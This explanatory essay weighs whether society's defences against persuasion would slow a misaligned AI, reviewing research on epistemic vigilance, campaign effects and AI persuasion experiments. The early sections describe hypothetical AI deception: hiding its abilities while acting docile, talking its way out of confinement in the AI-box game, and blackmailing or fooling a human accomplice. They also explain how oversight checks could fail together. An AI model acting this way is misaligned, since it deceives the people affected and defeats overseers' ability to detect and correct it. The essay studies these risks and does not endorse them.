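# The "intellectual immune system" objection: would society's defences slow a misaligned or superhuman AI?

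## What is the objection, and what would it have to show?

Some researchers fear that a misaligned or superhuman AI could gain great influence over human affairs largely by talking to people, whether it convinced them honestly or misled them. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not accept, and a superhuman AI is better than the best people at the task in question. Sceptics reply with the "intellectual immune system" objection, which holds that society has defences against bad ideas and dishonest speakers, much as a body has defences against germs, and that an AI would run into them. They argue that people are hard to convince, that scientists check what they hear, and that courts, regulators and newspapers catch abuses.

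Ordinary speech blurs persuasion and manipulation, but the difference matters for this dispute. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation means changing it by deceiving or pressuring them, or by exploiting a weakness. Researchers draw the line in different places. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), for example, cites work by Carroll and colleagues that defines manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, harm and covertness. The definition used here leaves out intent because a chatbot trained to win approval might learn to exploit a user's loneliness without having anything that deserves to be called a plan.

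Verification means checking a claim without relying on trust in whoever made it, for example by redoing a calculation or repeating an experiment. Institutional scrutiny is the checking of claims and conduct by courts, regulators, auditors, the press and organisations' own controls. The sceptics' argument needs both, because a manipulator who told only carefully chosen truths would pass verification every time.

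### The fear behind it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fear its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six abilities that could matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, lists them as strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. Bostrom called an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so a system slightly more persuasive than the best living salesman would not qualify.

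Bostrom described several ways an AI could use social manipulation. It could recruit human supporters and draw on their resources, persuade states and organisations to adopt some course of action, or, if its makers had confined it to an isolated computer, persuade its gatekeepers to let it out. Much of this would happen during what Bostrom called covert preparation, when the AI hides its abilities and acts docile until it no longer needs secrecy. He thought a single pliable accomplice would probably be enough, and retold a scenario in which an AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, then pays, blackmails or fools one person into mixing the vials that come back. He pointed out that fooling that person takes no more than human skill.

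The same summary quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who argued that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. The immune-system objection can be read as one specific version of that doubt, because it names the obstacles that would keep intelligence from turning into influence.

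A few experiments had already tested Bostrom's idea that an AI could talk its way past a gatekeeper. Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, had been arguing with people who wanted to keep any dangerous AI on sealed hardware with one text channel to the outside. He said a mind far above the human level would persuade its keeper to release it, and they replied that they could always say no. So in 2002 he proposed a game, now known as the AI-box experiment. He would play the AI and a doubter would play the gatekeeper. They would talk in a private chat for at least two hours, and he would pay the gatekeeper $10 if he failed to get out of the box. Nathan Russell played in March 2002 and David McFadzean played for $20 in July, and both let him out. Yudkowsky later reported winning one and losing two of three further games, played after people began offering stakes in the thousands of dollars.

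Three releases in five games, all with the same man playing the AI, prove very little. The players agreed never to reveal what they had said, so nobody can tell what worked, and every gatekeeper knew that no actual AI would get loose. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". But both of the 2002 gatekeepers had said they could not imagine what would change their minds, and a human then persuaded them, which does count against that particular kind of confidence.

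We can learn more from the rules, which Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game. The gatekeeper may not talk to friends or insist on a committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper tests a cancer cure offered by the AI, the AI player decides the result. The game therefore removes delay, outside advice and verification, so the only defence left is one person's resolve. A commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, an account by someone who lost as the AI, made the natural complaint that, faced with a real boxed AI, they would sleep on its arguments and discuss them with other smart people. Other rules handicap the AI. It may not offer real money, a release won by a verbal trick does not count, and it cannot seek help from anyone else, such as a night janitor with a phone.

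The worry reached a much larger audience through Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In a post of 25 October 2023, which University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, Altman expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general ...". He thought this might lead to "some very strange outcomes", but didn't name any. If he is right about the order, a system that persuades brilliantly might still plan no better than a person, which could limit how effectively it used that skill. But people would have to face it without superhuman AI to help them check its claims.

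By October 2025 Altman's emphasis had shifted to accidental persuasion by AI, which he said in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) worried him more than an intentional takeover. Accidental influence is also a problem for the sceptic, because there is no plot for an auditor or a journalist to uncover. *Artificial Influence* (2023) had already raised the possibility that widespread, highly persuasive AI could contribute to a loss of human control. It considered prohibition, labelling of AI agents, truthful AI and legal remedies, and concluded that none would be airtight.

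### The argument in premises

Sceptics usually offer the parts of their case separately. Put together, the parts make an argument like this:

1. Individuals resist unwelcome influence. Adults weigh who is speaking and whether a claim fits what they already know (psychologists call these habits epistemic vigilance), and they seldom change an important belief or action on the word of someone they have no reason to trust.
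2. Science tests claims. Researchers check proofs and repeat experiments, so a false claim eventually fails however well its author argues.
3. Institutions detect and correct abuse. Auditors, reporters, regulators and courts look for fraud and can punish or reverse it.
4. An AI that sought great influence through people would have to get past all of these defences.
5. So the defences would stop it, or slow it, or expose it.

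*Risks from AI persuasion* makes about as strong a case for the first premise as a sceptic could, though its author takes the danger seriously. Our ancestors benefited from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted party to steer a person. The essay also finds no clear example of an easy way to influence people at scale. But this reasoning applies to short encounters with strangers, and people may come to spend hours with AI companions, tutors and assistants. If an assistant keeps being right about things its users can check, they will come to trust it on things they can't.

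The essay also proposes a test that makes the premise more precise. A person is warned that they are about to talk to an AI that may lie and can fabricate realistic video, then talks to it for as long as they like. If there is an even chance that they come away trusting the AI above their other sources of information, and still do over the next few days, then AI has reached what the essay calls highly competent persuasion. A system that could do this despite the warning would largely refute premise 1.

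Premise 4 gets the least attention, though it probably deserves the most. Peer review, for example, does not stop an engineer with the right password from copying a file. *Online Influence Campaigns* argues that manipulating even a few key individuals could enable catastrophic outcomes, and Bostrom's lone accomplice is an extreme case. An AI that broke into a computer system might not have to convince anyone. The objection therefore covers only influence that works through human judgement and has to pass several checks.

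Even where they do, it matters whether the checks fail independently. Suppose the citizen, the scientist and the regulator each let through one attempt in ten. If they fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. But if they all consult the same AI system, whatever fools one of them is likely to fool the others, and the share that gets past all three rises towards one in ten. Engineers call this correlated failure, which means that several checks fail together because they share a cause.

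### Stopped, slowed or exposed

The argument's conclusion contains three claims that differ greatly in strength, and people who debate it often switch from one to another.

The claim that society's defences would stop a misaligned or superhuman AI covers every attempt, including attempts by systems more capable than any that now exist. A long record of failed propaganda can't establish that, because it shows only what past persuaders could do. A sceptic would need some reason why greater ability stops helping. Perhaps there is a limit to how far words can move people, or perhaps some checks work regardless of the speaker's skill, just as a valid proof stays valid whoever wrote it. The defences would also have to withstand repeated attempts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a system that makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

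The objection is that society's defences would slow an AI down, so the evidence for it has to include some measure of time. It should show how much longer an AI takes to win a following, a contract or a change in the law when people resist than when nobody does. It should also show what developers and the AI each gain from the delay. Two years of delay are worth having if developers use them to find out that something is wrong and fix it. If the AI grows more capable over the same two years while its overseers learn nothing, the delay may have helped the AI instead.

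Exposure is more achievable, because a defence that cannot stop every attempt may still catch one of the failures. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that somebody notices a failed one. If each attempt is independent of the last, the chance that the AI succeeds before anyone notices a failure is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

If *p* is one in a thousand and *d* is one in a hundred, the AI gets through unnoticed about 9 per cent of the time, so even a rather inattentive society would probably get a warning. If *p* rises to one in ten and *d* stays the same, the AI gets through unnoticed about 92 per cent of the time. The case for a warning therefore depends heavily on the AI failing often, and a capable system could fail less often by learning from its mistakes or by waiting until the odds were good.

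Once people notice the attempt, somebody also has to trace it to the AI, tell a person with the power to act, and convince that person while action can still work. Early signs may well be ambiguous, because an AI that is gathering influence might look like a popular product for quite a while.

None of these outcomes guarantees the others. A person who ignores a manipulative message and tells nobody has stopped that attempt but has not warned anyone else. Slowness can also make exposure less likely. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) repeats the comparison with a frog in slowly heating water, where small risks add up and wear down resilience without any single decisive event. Such a process might go on for many years without alarming anyone.

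### The comparison with an immune system

Writers were discussing mental immunity, for quite different purposes, before the argument about AI persuasion began. One use comes from memetics, which studies ideas as things that copy themselves from mind to mind. The field grew out of the word "meme", which the biologist Richard Dawkins coined in 1976. In *Viruses of the Mind*, a 1992 lecture aimed mainly at religion, Dawkins compared children to immune-deficient patients. He argued that evolution has shaped children to absorb their culture quickly, which leaves them open to "mental infections that adults might brush off".

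The Extropians, a circle of technological optimists, wanted nearly the reverse. Goertzel, in *The Extropian Creed*, dates the first issue of their magazine *Extropy* to the late summer of 1988. Max More and T.O. Morrow edited it, and the run was 50 copies. It carried enthusiastic pieces on machine intelligence and life extension. According to Deku-shrub, who has pieced together most of the early issues, the magazine's first subtitle was "Vaccine For Future Shock". Future shock was the writer Alvin Toffler's term for distress from too much change in too short a time. The vaccine was meant to help people stop recoiling from radical ideas.

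The phrase "intellectual immune system" goes back at least to the 1990s. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's online notebook entry *"Intellectual immune systems" or "intellectual self-defense"* describes the ability to recognise a bad idea and mentions Karl Popper on criticism. (It is dated 3 October 1994, though its reading list includes a chapter from 2022.) On a physics forum, coberst, in *How does the human intellectual immune system work?*, used the phrase for an automatic reaction that protects established ideas and can shut out valuable new ones. Catholic Exchange's *We Need to Build An Intellectual Immune System* (2019) also uses it, with no connection to AI. The phrase doesn't belong to any one author, and in the AI debate it is best taken as a label for a family of arguments.

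A few researchers think minds literally have immune systems. In Prosocial World's *the science of mental immunity has arrived*, the philosopher Andy Norman argued that mental immune systems are real and proposed a science of them called "cognitive immunology". Norman drew on inoculation research, which *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces to William McGuire's 1961 analogy between vaccination and exposure to weakened arguments. Luke Johnson, writing for AFCEA, an American association for military communications, extended the model from single minds to communities of networked minds, which brings it close to the kind of defence the objection relies on. *Do Minds Have Immune Systems?* (Norman, Johnson and van der Linden, 2024) conceded that the answer depends on how one defines an immune system, and offered a new definition. One of Norman's friends, who at first "absolutely loved" the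 idea, described growing doubts about the metaphor in Prosocial World's *Evolving My View on Mental Immunity* (2023).

For the AI question it hardly matters who wins that argument. People with perfectly real immune systems die of infections.

The comparison does help in thinking about time. A body has to detect an unfamiliar germ and then spend days building a targeted response, while the germ multiplies. It usually responds faster to a germ it has met before. Similarly, a new kind of fraud seems to succeed more often before people learn to recognise it than after. The questions for AI are therefore how fast its influence would grow compared with society's response, and whether a first encounter would leave people able to learn from it.

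The comparison misleads in other respects. The Catholic Exchange essay describes immunity as telling self from non-self, but whether an idea is foreign is a poor test of whether it is true. A defence that rejects the unfamiliar will reject good ideas along with bad ones. Multicore's *Memetic Immune System* quotes the blogger Phil Goetz, who thought that a culture's antibodies against its own dangerous ideas are often just illogical blind spots that let people hold an idea without acting on it. Defences can also protect bad ideas. Prosocial World's *Bad Ideas Recruit the Mind's Immune System to Protect Themselves* (2022) likens some beliefs to a spreading cancer that uses the body's own defences to protect itself. Someone who has learned to distrust every outside source is hard to persuade of anything new, including that their existing beliefs are false.

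In *Immunity for non-experts*, Fagan (2026) rejects the popular habit of rating immune systems as "strong" or "weak" because she considers it incompatible with current science. The same caution applies to societies, where it is more useful to ask what the defences protect against than whether they are strong.

Unlike a germ, an AI could study the defences it faced and plan around them. It would also be a new sort of speaker. Whatever wariness people evolved was for dealing with other humans, who had limited time, faces to read and reputations to lose. Pollak and colleagues argue that language models lead people to use the ordinary vocabulary of minds, though the models lack many of the properties that used to justify it. They argue that one result is that the criteria for "who counts as a reliable witness" are eroding. They present this as a hypothesis about a change still under way. If it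 is right, the habits that premise 1 relies on may be least dependable with the kind of speaker the objection is about.

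## How hard were people to persuade before AI?

Long before anyone could test AI persuasion, psychologists and political scientists had gathered a good deal of evidence that people are hard to persuade. Most of it concerns human persuaders with limited time, such as politicians, advertisers and door-to-door canvassers. It gives fairly good support to the sceptics' first premise, that individuals resist unwelcome influence, but how far it applies to AI depends on why people resisted.

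### How people check what they hear

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation. Listeners want true and useful information, while speakers want to produce some effect, and a falsehood may produce it better. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. Since people listen to each other all day, the paper argues, they must be able to sort good information from bad well enough to benefit overall. It compares this to walking through a crowd, where people trust strangers not to bump into them because everyone is watching everyone else a little.

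On their account, listeners start checking a sentence while they are still working out what it means. Understanding it brings related beliefs to mind, and any clash with them shows up straight away. Suppose Andy believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells him that Gil is 22. Andy knows that medical training takes many years, so he has to doubt either Lucy or his belief about Gil's job. If he thinks Lucy is unreliable, he can ignore her, and if he was only guessing about the job, he can drop the guess. If he trusts Lucy and is sure about the job, he has to stop and think.

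To decide whether to trust a speaker, people judge whether she knows the facts and whether she means to share them honestly. Both can change with the subject and the occasion. For example, someone may be a reliable source on Japanese prints except when she is trying to sell one. Children begin to make these judgements early. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate and kind, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest person will say false things.

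Adults often take short cuts when deciding whom to trust. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did (correlation 0.73). People are also poor at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even after training, and this includes lies told by three-year-olds.

A speaker who can't rely on trust can offer an argument instead. Suppose Barbara tells Andy that their friend Steve has a new girlfriend, and Andy doubts it. She can mention how often Steve has been visiting New York, and Andy then needs only to see that the visits are evidence for her claim. This is a legitimate way to persuade, but it also shows how a skilled speaker can get past a listener's doubts. Andy checks the claim against the few beliefs he has in mind at that moment, and Barbara chose one of them by mentioning the visits.

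Older research suggested that people believe first and check later. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When distracted during the signal, participants tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues replied that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment in 2005 with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. That is a good reply, but it implies that people check least when a claim seems unimportant to them, which a patient persuader could exploit.

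### Stubborn or gullible?

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the 2010 paper, made the best-known case that people are not gullible in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). "If anything, we're too hard rather than too easy to influence," he wrote in Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*.

Mercier thinks humans probably started out distrustful and became more open as they got better at checking what they were told. Many people imagine the reverse, an arms race in which our ancestors started out gullible and slowly learned suspicion. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Mercier pointed out that chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to where something is, because they have little reason to trust one another. If humans began in a similar state, someone who loses the ability to check claims should become more stubborn. Mercier thinks this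 already happens online, where people can't tell where a claim came from or argue with whoever made it, and so mostly ignore what they disagree with.

He also thinks that rejecting accurate information is the main problem today. People who refuse vaccines or believe that an election was stolen have all heard the correct version somewhere and rejected it. Some odd beliefs also seem to have little effect on how the people who profess them behave. An employee who has watched the boss shred documents tends to keep quiet out of fear, while people who say that the CIA organised the 11 September attacks say so openly, apparently without fearing retaliation from an agency they describe as all-powerful.

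A trusting nature doesn't make someone an easy target either. Harkness's (2020) review of the book describes experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were also the best at working out whom to trust. This may be because they had more practice.

Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, draws on Mercier but puts more weight on motives. In Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, he says that people generally reject what others tell them unless it fits their existing beliefs, comes with a good argument, or comes from someone they have positive reasons to trust. Even that trust depends on incentives. He considers his mother extraordinarily trustworthy, for example, but wouldn't believe her in a poker game. He adds that people often look for reasons to believe what already suits them, and that pundits compete to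 supply those reasons in what he calls a marketplace of rationalisations. A misleading article may therefore have changed far fewer minds than its readership suggests, because most of its readers already agreed with it.

Williams and Sperber's group disagree, at least in emphasis, about how listeners respond when they have no reason to trust or doubt a claim. Williams thinks they reject it, whereas in the 2010 paper they accept it unless vigilance turns up a reason for doubt. Listeners would therefore disbelieve an unfamiliar AI that gave no cause for alarm on Williams's account, but believe it on the other. The Hopi experiments suggest that the response depends on how much the listener cares.

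Mercier's way of counting errors is also somewhat questionable. Rejecting a truth and accepting a falsehood are often the same event, since a parent who disbelieves the doctor about a vaccine has usually believed someone else. The count is also a poor guide to the damage, because a person may ignore a thousand advertisements and then lose their savings to one phone scam. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are less gullible than commonly thought, but finds Mercier far less convincing when he argues that deception is relatively rare and unsuccessful.

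In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin suggested that modern media might defeat our evolved defences as junk food defeats our appetites. Mercier answered that even overweight people exceed their calorie target by only about 10 per cent, which he thought wasn't so bad given the temptation. But eating 10 per cent too much every day for years is enough to make someone fat. If small errors of belief add up in the same way, people's generally good judgement would slow a persistent manipulator but not stop it.

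People who are slow to believe a manipulative AI may be equally slow to believe a researcher who catches it and warns them.

### Elections and propaganda

American election campaigns provide some of the best measurements of resistance to persuasion, because they spend heavily on changing minds and sometimes let researchers choose at random whom they contact. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments, which are randomised studies in everyday settings, with nine new studies of door-to-door canvassing.

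In most of the new studies, a canvassing organisation first recruited voters to an online survey on many subjects. Canvassers then visited them and gave those who answered the door either a pitch for a candidate or a placebo message. Afterwards the organisation surveyed both groups again. Since both groups had opened the door and talked to a canvasser, researchers could attribute a difference between them to the pitch.

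The earlier experiments gave these average effects on support for the campaign's side:

| Setting in Kalla and Broockman | Average effect, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
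| Primary elections | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measures | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

The paper's best guess was that campaign contact in the last two months of a general election persuaded about one voter in 800. Its most optimistic estimate was one in 175. The results were similar when the researchers included their own studies, with personal contact by phone or at the door having an average effect of 0.6 percentage points and an interval that included zero.

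Kalla and Broockman attribute this to party labels and competition between campaigns. Close to a general election, most voters know which party they prefer and have already heard the campaigns' arguments. Earlier in the year, campaigns can persuade voters temporarily. In Ohio in 2016, canvassing in late August and early September raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about six points, but the gain had vanished by election day, and the same programme had no effect when repeated later. Persuasion worked better on ballot measures, which carry no party label.

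A few campaigns succeeded late in a general election. Before the 2008 Senate race in Oregon, an abortion-rights group used a survey to find voters who shared its views, many of whom didn't realise that the Republican senator was not consistently on their side. It sent leaflets only to those voters, and support moved by about four points. In a brief for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that one organisation used early experiments to find persuadable voters and gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state. They warn in the full paper that these late successes could be flukes, and that few campaigns could afford the work needed to repeat them. Expense is a weak defence against AI, though, because an assistant that already talks to millions of people might learn who is persuadable without a survey.

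The near-zero figure covers less than people who quote it sometimes assume. Most of the experiments measured one extra contact, so they can't rule out small effects that add up over a whole campaign, and there were few good studies of television or online advertising. The figure also describes only effects on which candidate people supported. In North Carolina, canvassers who failed to change that still raised turnout by nearly two points.

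The experiments are good evidence of how well a short pitch from a stranger works when voters have a party to follow and an opponent is answering back. An AI might seek influence over questions with no party line and no active opponent, such as which software a hospital buys or how a new technical rule is worded. Those look more like ballot measures, where a shift of three percentage points can decide a close vote.

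Propaganda under a dictatorship has no opposing campaign to compete with. *Not Born Yesterday*, the University of New England's announcement of a talk by Mercier, counts Nazi propaganda among the failures of mass persuasion. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues, 2015) found more mixed results by comparing parts of Germany with better and worse radio reception. While the Weimar government controlled political broadcasting, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor and the broadcasts turned pro-Nazi, radio increased support for the party, and it later helped the party recruit members and encouraged ordinary citizens to denounce Jews. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak.

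That fits Williams's view that propaganda mostly serves people who already lean towards it. This is little comfort, because strengthening an existing hatred was enough to get people denounced. *Risks from AI persuasion* reviews propaganda and misinformation and finds measurable effects mostly around one or two percentage points of vote share, but the exposure was often tiny too, sometimes minutes of television a week.

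### Fraud, cults and honest mistakes

Sperber and colleagues (2010) are much more pessimistic about vigilance across whole populations, which they call "short-sighted", than about vigilance between two people talking. A listener who hears the same thing from ten acquaintances may take it as ten pieces of evidence, even though all ten got it from one source. Reputations are especially prone to this, since people often accept and repeat them simply because others do.

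Bernard Madoff's investment fraud shows that a good reputation can mislead even people with professional advisers. When the fraud collapsed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, nearly all of it fictitious. The clients had lost less than $20 billion of their own money. Many were wealthy and had professional advisers. They could see steady returns and other respectable investors, but Madoff controlled the returns, and the other investors were relying on the same appearances. The fraud ran for many years without most clients detecting it, and it ended when they asked for more cash than he had.

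Cults combine a leader's reputation with isolation from dissent. According to Sperber's group, followers can come to trust a guru more than any source they have tested for themselves. If he then says something that makes no sense, they assume that they have misunderstood it and ask him what it means. They still notice the clash with their existing beliefs, but they let him resolve it. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a circle of believers who didn't welcome dissenters and made it hard for even a neutral observer to attend officially public meetings. Members of such a group rarely hear objections that might make them more vigilant.

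Over several years, the preacher Jim Jones persuaded hundreds of adults to give up property and move to Jonestown, his settlement in a remote jungle in Guyana. More than 900 people, many of them children, died there in November 1978, but armed guards were present, so the deaths can't be credited simply to persuasion. We can't learn much about Jones's kind of influence from a canvasser's ten-minute conversation on a doorstep. He won over few people by the standards of a national election, but far more than the single accomplice in Bostrom's scenario.

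Vigilance works least well against a trusted source who is sincerely wrong. For around two thousand years, European physicians bled patients for all sorts of illnesses. The doctors believed in the treatment, so patients had no deceit to detect, and it agreed with what most educated people believed about the body. Bloodletting would have passed every check described above. Individual good sense was not enough to expose such errors, and it eventually took verification, in which treated patients were compared with untreated ones.

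### A speaker without the usual cues

All of this evidence concerns human speakers. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, January 2026) proposes that language models may get past people's vigilance because they don't give the cues that people have evolved and learned to look for. A person who explains a difficult subject fluently usually knows it, but a language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. A human adviser has to give up time to offer patient attention, while a model gives up almost nothing. Customers are wary of a salesman on commission, but a chatbot has no visible stake in what its user believes.

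Maynard calls these features "honest non-signals" because the model isn't faking its fluency or attentiveness, but these qualities don't indicate what they would in a person. He adds that the problem could get worse if users ask the model whether an argument is sound, which leaves the checking to the model as well as the work. Training on human approval could also make it worse, he says, because it tends to produce sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, without the scheming that might expose a human flatterer.

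Maynard acknowledges that nobody had yet tested the hypothesis directly, but there is better evidence for its separate parts. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people judge fluent statements to be truer, and Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that this happens even when people know enough to see that the statement is false. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2024 that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. A 2025 survey of 666 people by Gerlich found less critical thinking among heavier users of AI, but perhaps less critical people use it more. Maynard also cites an experiment in which AI-written messages shifted attitudes more than human-written ones, but it measured short-term changes of opinion, which could equally come from better arguments.

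If trained adults can't tell when a three-year-old is lying, they never learned much from hesitations and facial expressions, so people lose less than it seems when a speaker lacks them. People have also judged letters and books for centuries without hearing the author pause. The missing motive seems more serious to me than the missing hesitation, because people are fairly good at asking what a speaker stands to gain.

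 That question still has an answer for a chatbot, since the company behind it has interests, but users may not think to ask it.

People can also learn to be wary. Maynard notes that much wariness is cultural, and that the public became sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century. He expects vigilance to hold up better when users have been warned that a system may mislead them, know the subject well, compare several sources, or repeatedly catch the system making mistakes. But he speculates that sophisticated users may be more exposed, because they use AI more and are confident that they would notice a problem. If so, the officials and engineers whose approval an AI might need could be among the more exposed.

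A direct test would keep the argument the same and change the speaker. Researchers could give people equally fluent passages, some true and some false, from an AI and from a human expert, and see whether people believe the false ones more when they come from the AI. Maynard suggests adding signs of uncertainty to AI answers to see whether misplaced trust falls, and checking whether people notice flattery less readily from a machine than from a person. He also proposes following users over time to see how quickly they learn appropriate scepticism. This would depend heavily on the kind of mistake the AI makes, because users can learn only from errors they notice.

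## How persuasive are AI systems when people agree to talk to them?

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign participants to a message or a conversation and question them afterwards. Typically, a participant says how far they agree with a political statement, chats by text for about ten minutes with an AI instructed to argue for one side, and then answers the question again. A control group skips the persuasion or chats about something neutral. Everyone has signed up for a paid study, so the experiments measure how persuasive an AI is once people are already listening.

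*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, which involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Across all the versions tested, a conversation moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. Talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of those conversations remained.

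Much of this research comes from one team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, so results from other groups are especially useful. The institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that the team has run dozens of studies, with over 80,000 participants in total.

### What a shift in points means

A ten-point effect means that the average rating ended up ten points higher in the group the AI tried to persuade than in the control group, not that one person in ten changed sides. Everybody might have moved from 40 to 50, or a fifth might have moved by 50 points while the rest didn't move. Somebody who goes from 20 to 30 still opposes the policy and will probably vote as before.

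*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, which measured changes in the share of people who favoured a policy. One question was whether immigrants who are in the United States illegally should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Talking to an AI raised the share in favour by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. On the minimum wage, the AI's effect was 13.6 points and the video's was about 5.9. The video figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier experiment, because the new video showed up as a blank page.

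Those numbers also have caveats. Chen and colleagues treated indifference as a lack of support, so they counted a participant who moved from indifference to mild agreement as a convert. They also asked the question immediately afterwards. The typical chat included 614 words from the AI, far more than fit into a one-minute video, so some of the AI's lead may come from the chat's greater length.

Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) ran a harder test of persuasion by having 12 models talk to voters about national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. If so, party loyalty protects voters less in a long conversation than the doorstep studies suggest. But Chen and colleagues point out that the figures for advertisements came from earlier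 experiments, with different people in different settings.

Tadepalli also describes a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average. The results varied widely with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuasion or do it for a living. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The conversations in the three experiments on opinions were about ten British policy questions and lasted a median of 14 minutes.

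The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people, 87 winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament and 56 world championship debaters. The experts chose their issues, researched them beforehand and competed for cash bonuses of £1,000. Each debater also practised on about five real participants, for a total of roughly an hour and a half. For the third experiment, the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The canvassers received the issues a week in advance, earned £140 an hour and could also win the bonuses.

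In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points, about 6 points more than the debaters did. It beat the canvassers by nearly the same margin, and no individual human did better than the AI. Within each human group, individuals differed very little, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If a few people are exceptionally persuasive, they have little chance to show it in a text chat with a stranger about policy.

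The researchers then built a coaching tool that let 43 of the elite debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have said at key moments. Coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the same experiment, some participants talked to an AI that had to keep its messages to about the length of a debater's and take about as long as a debater to send them.

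| Persuader in Hackenburg and colleagues | Words per message | Delay before each message | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

When slowed down, the AI was about as persuasive as a coached champion, and the rest of its advantage came from how much it could write and how fast. This extra advantage probably depends on text, because nobody in a meeting or on a phone call could take in 300 words in a second. But an AI as persuasive as a coached champion would be formidable even at human speed if it could hold a million conversations at once.

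The rules of the experiment held the humans back somewhat, since they could not paste in prepared answers or start typing until their partner had replied. They were also talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a family doctor or an old friend might do much better. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) uses "persuasion" for a broad range of abilities, including building relationships and inventing ideologies, and a short policy chat tests few of them.

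The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, while the American field experiments on late campaign contact found an average effect close to zero. The outcomes differ, since the first is a rating and the second is support for a candidate. Still, the gap suggests that a good part of the effect in these studies comes from the setting, which helps an AI as much as a human. A willing participant discusses a policy without a party label and answers the question straight afterwards.

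Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants again about the policies they had discussed five to ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. To change opinions permanently, an AI would therefore have to keep talking to people, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

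### Many claims, little tailoring

In these experiments, AI systems persuaded people mostly by giving them many facts, or claims that looked like facts, rather than by reading their personalities and exploiting their weak points.

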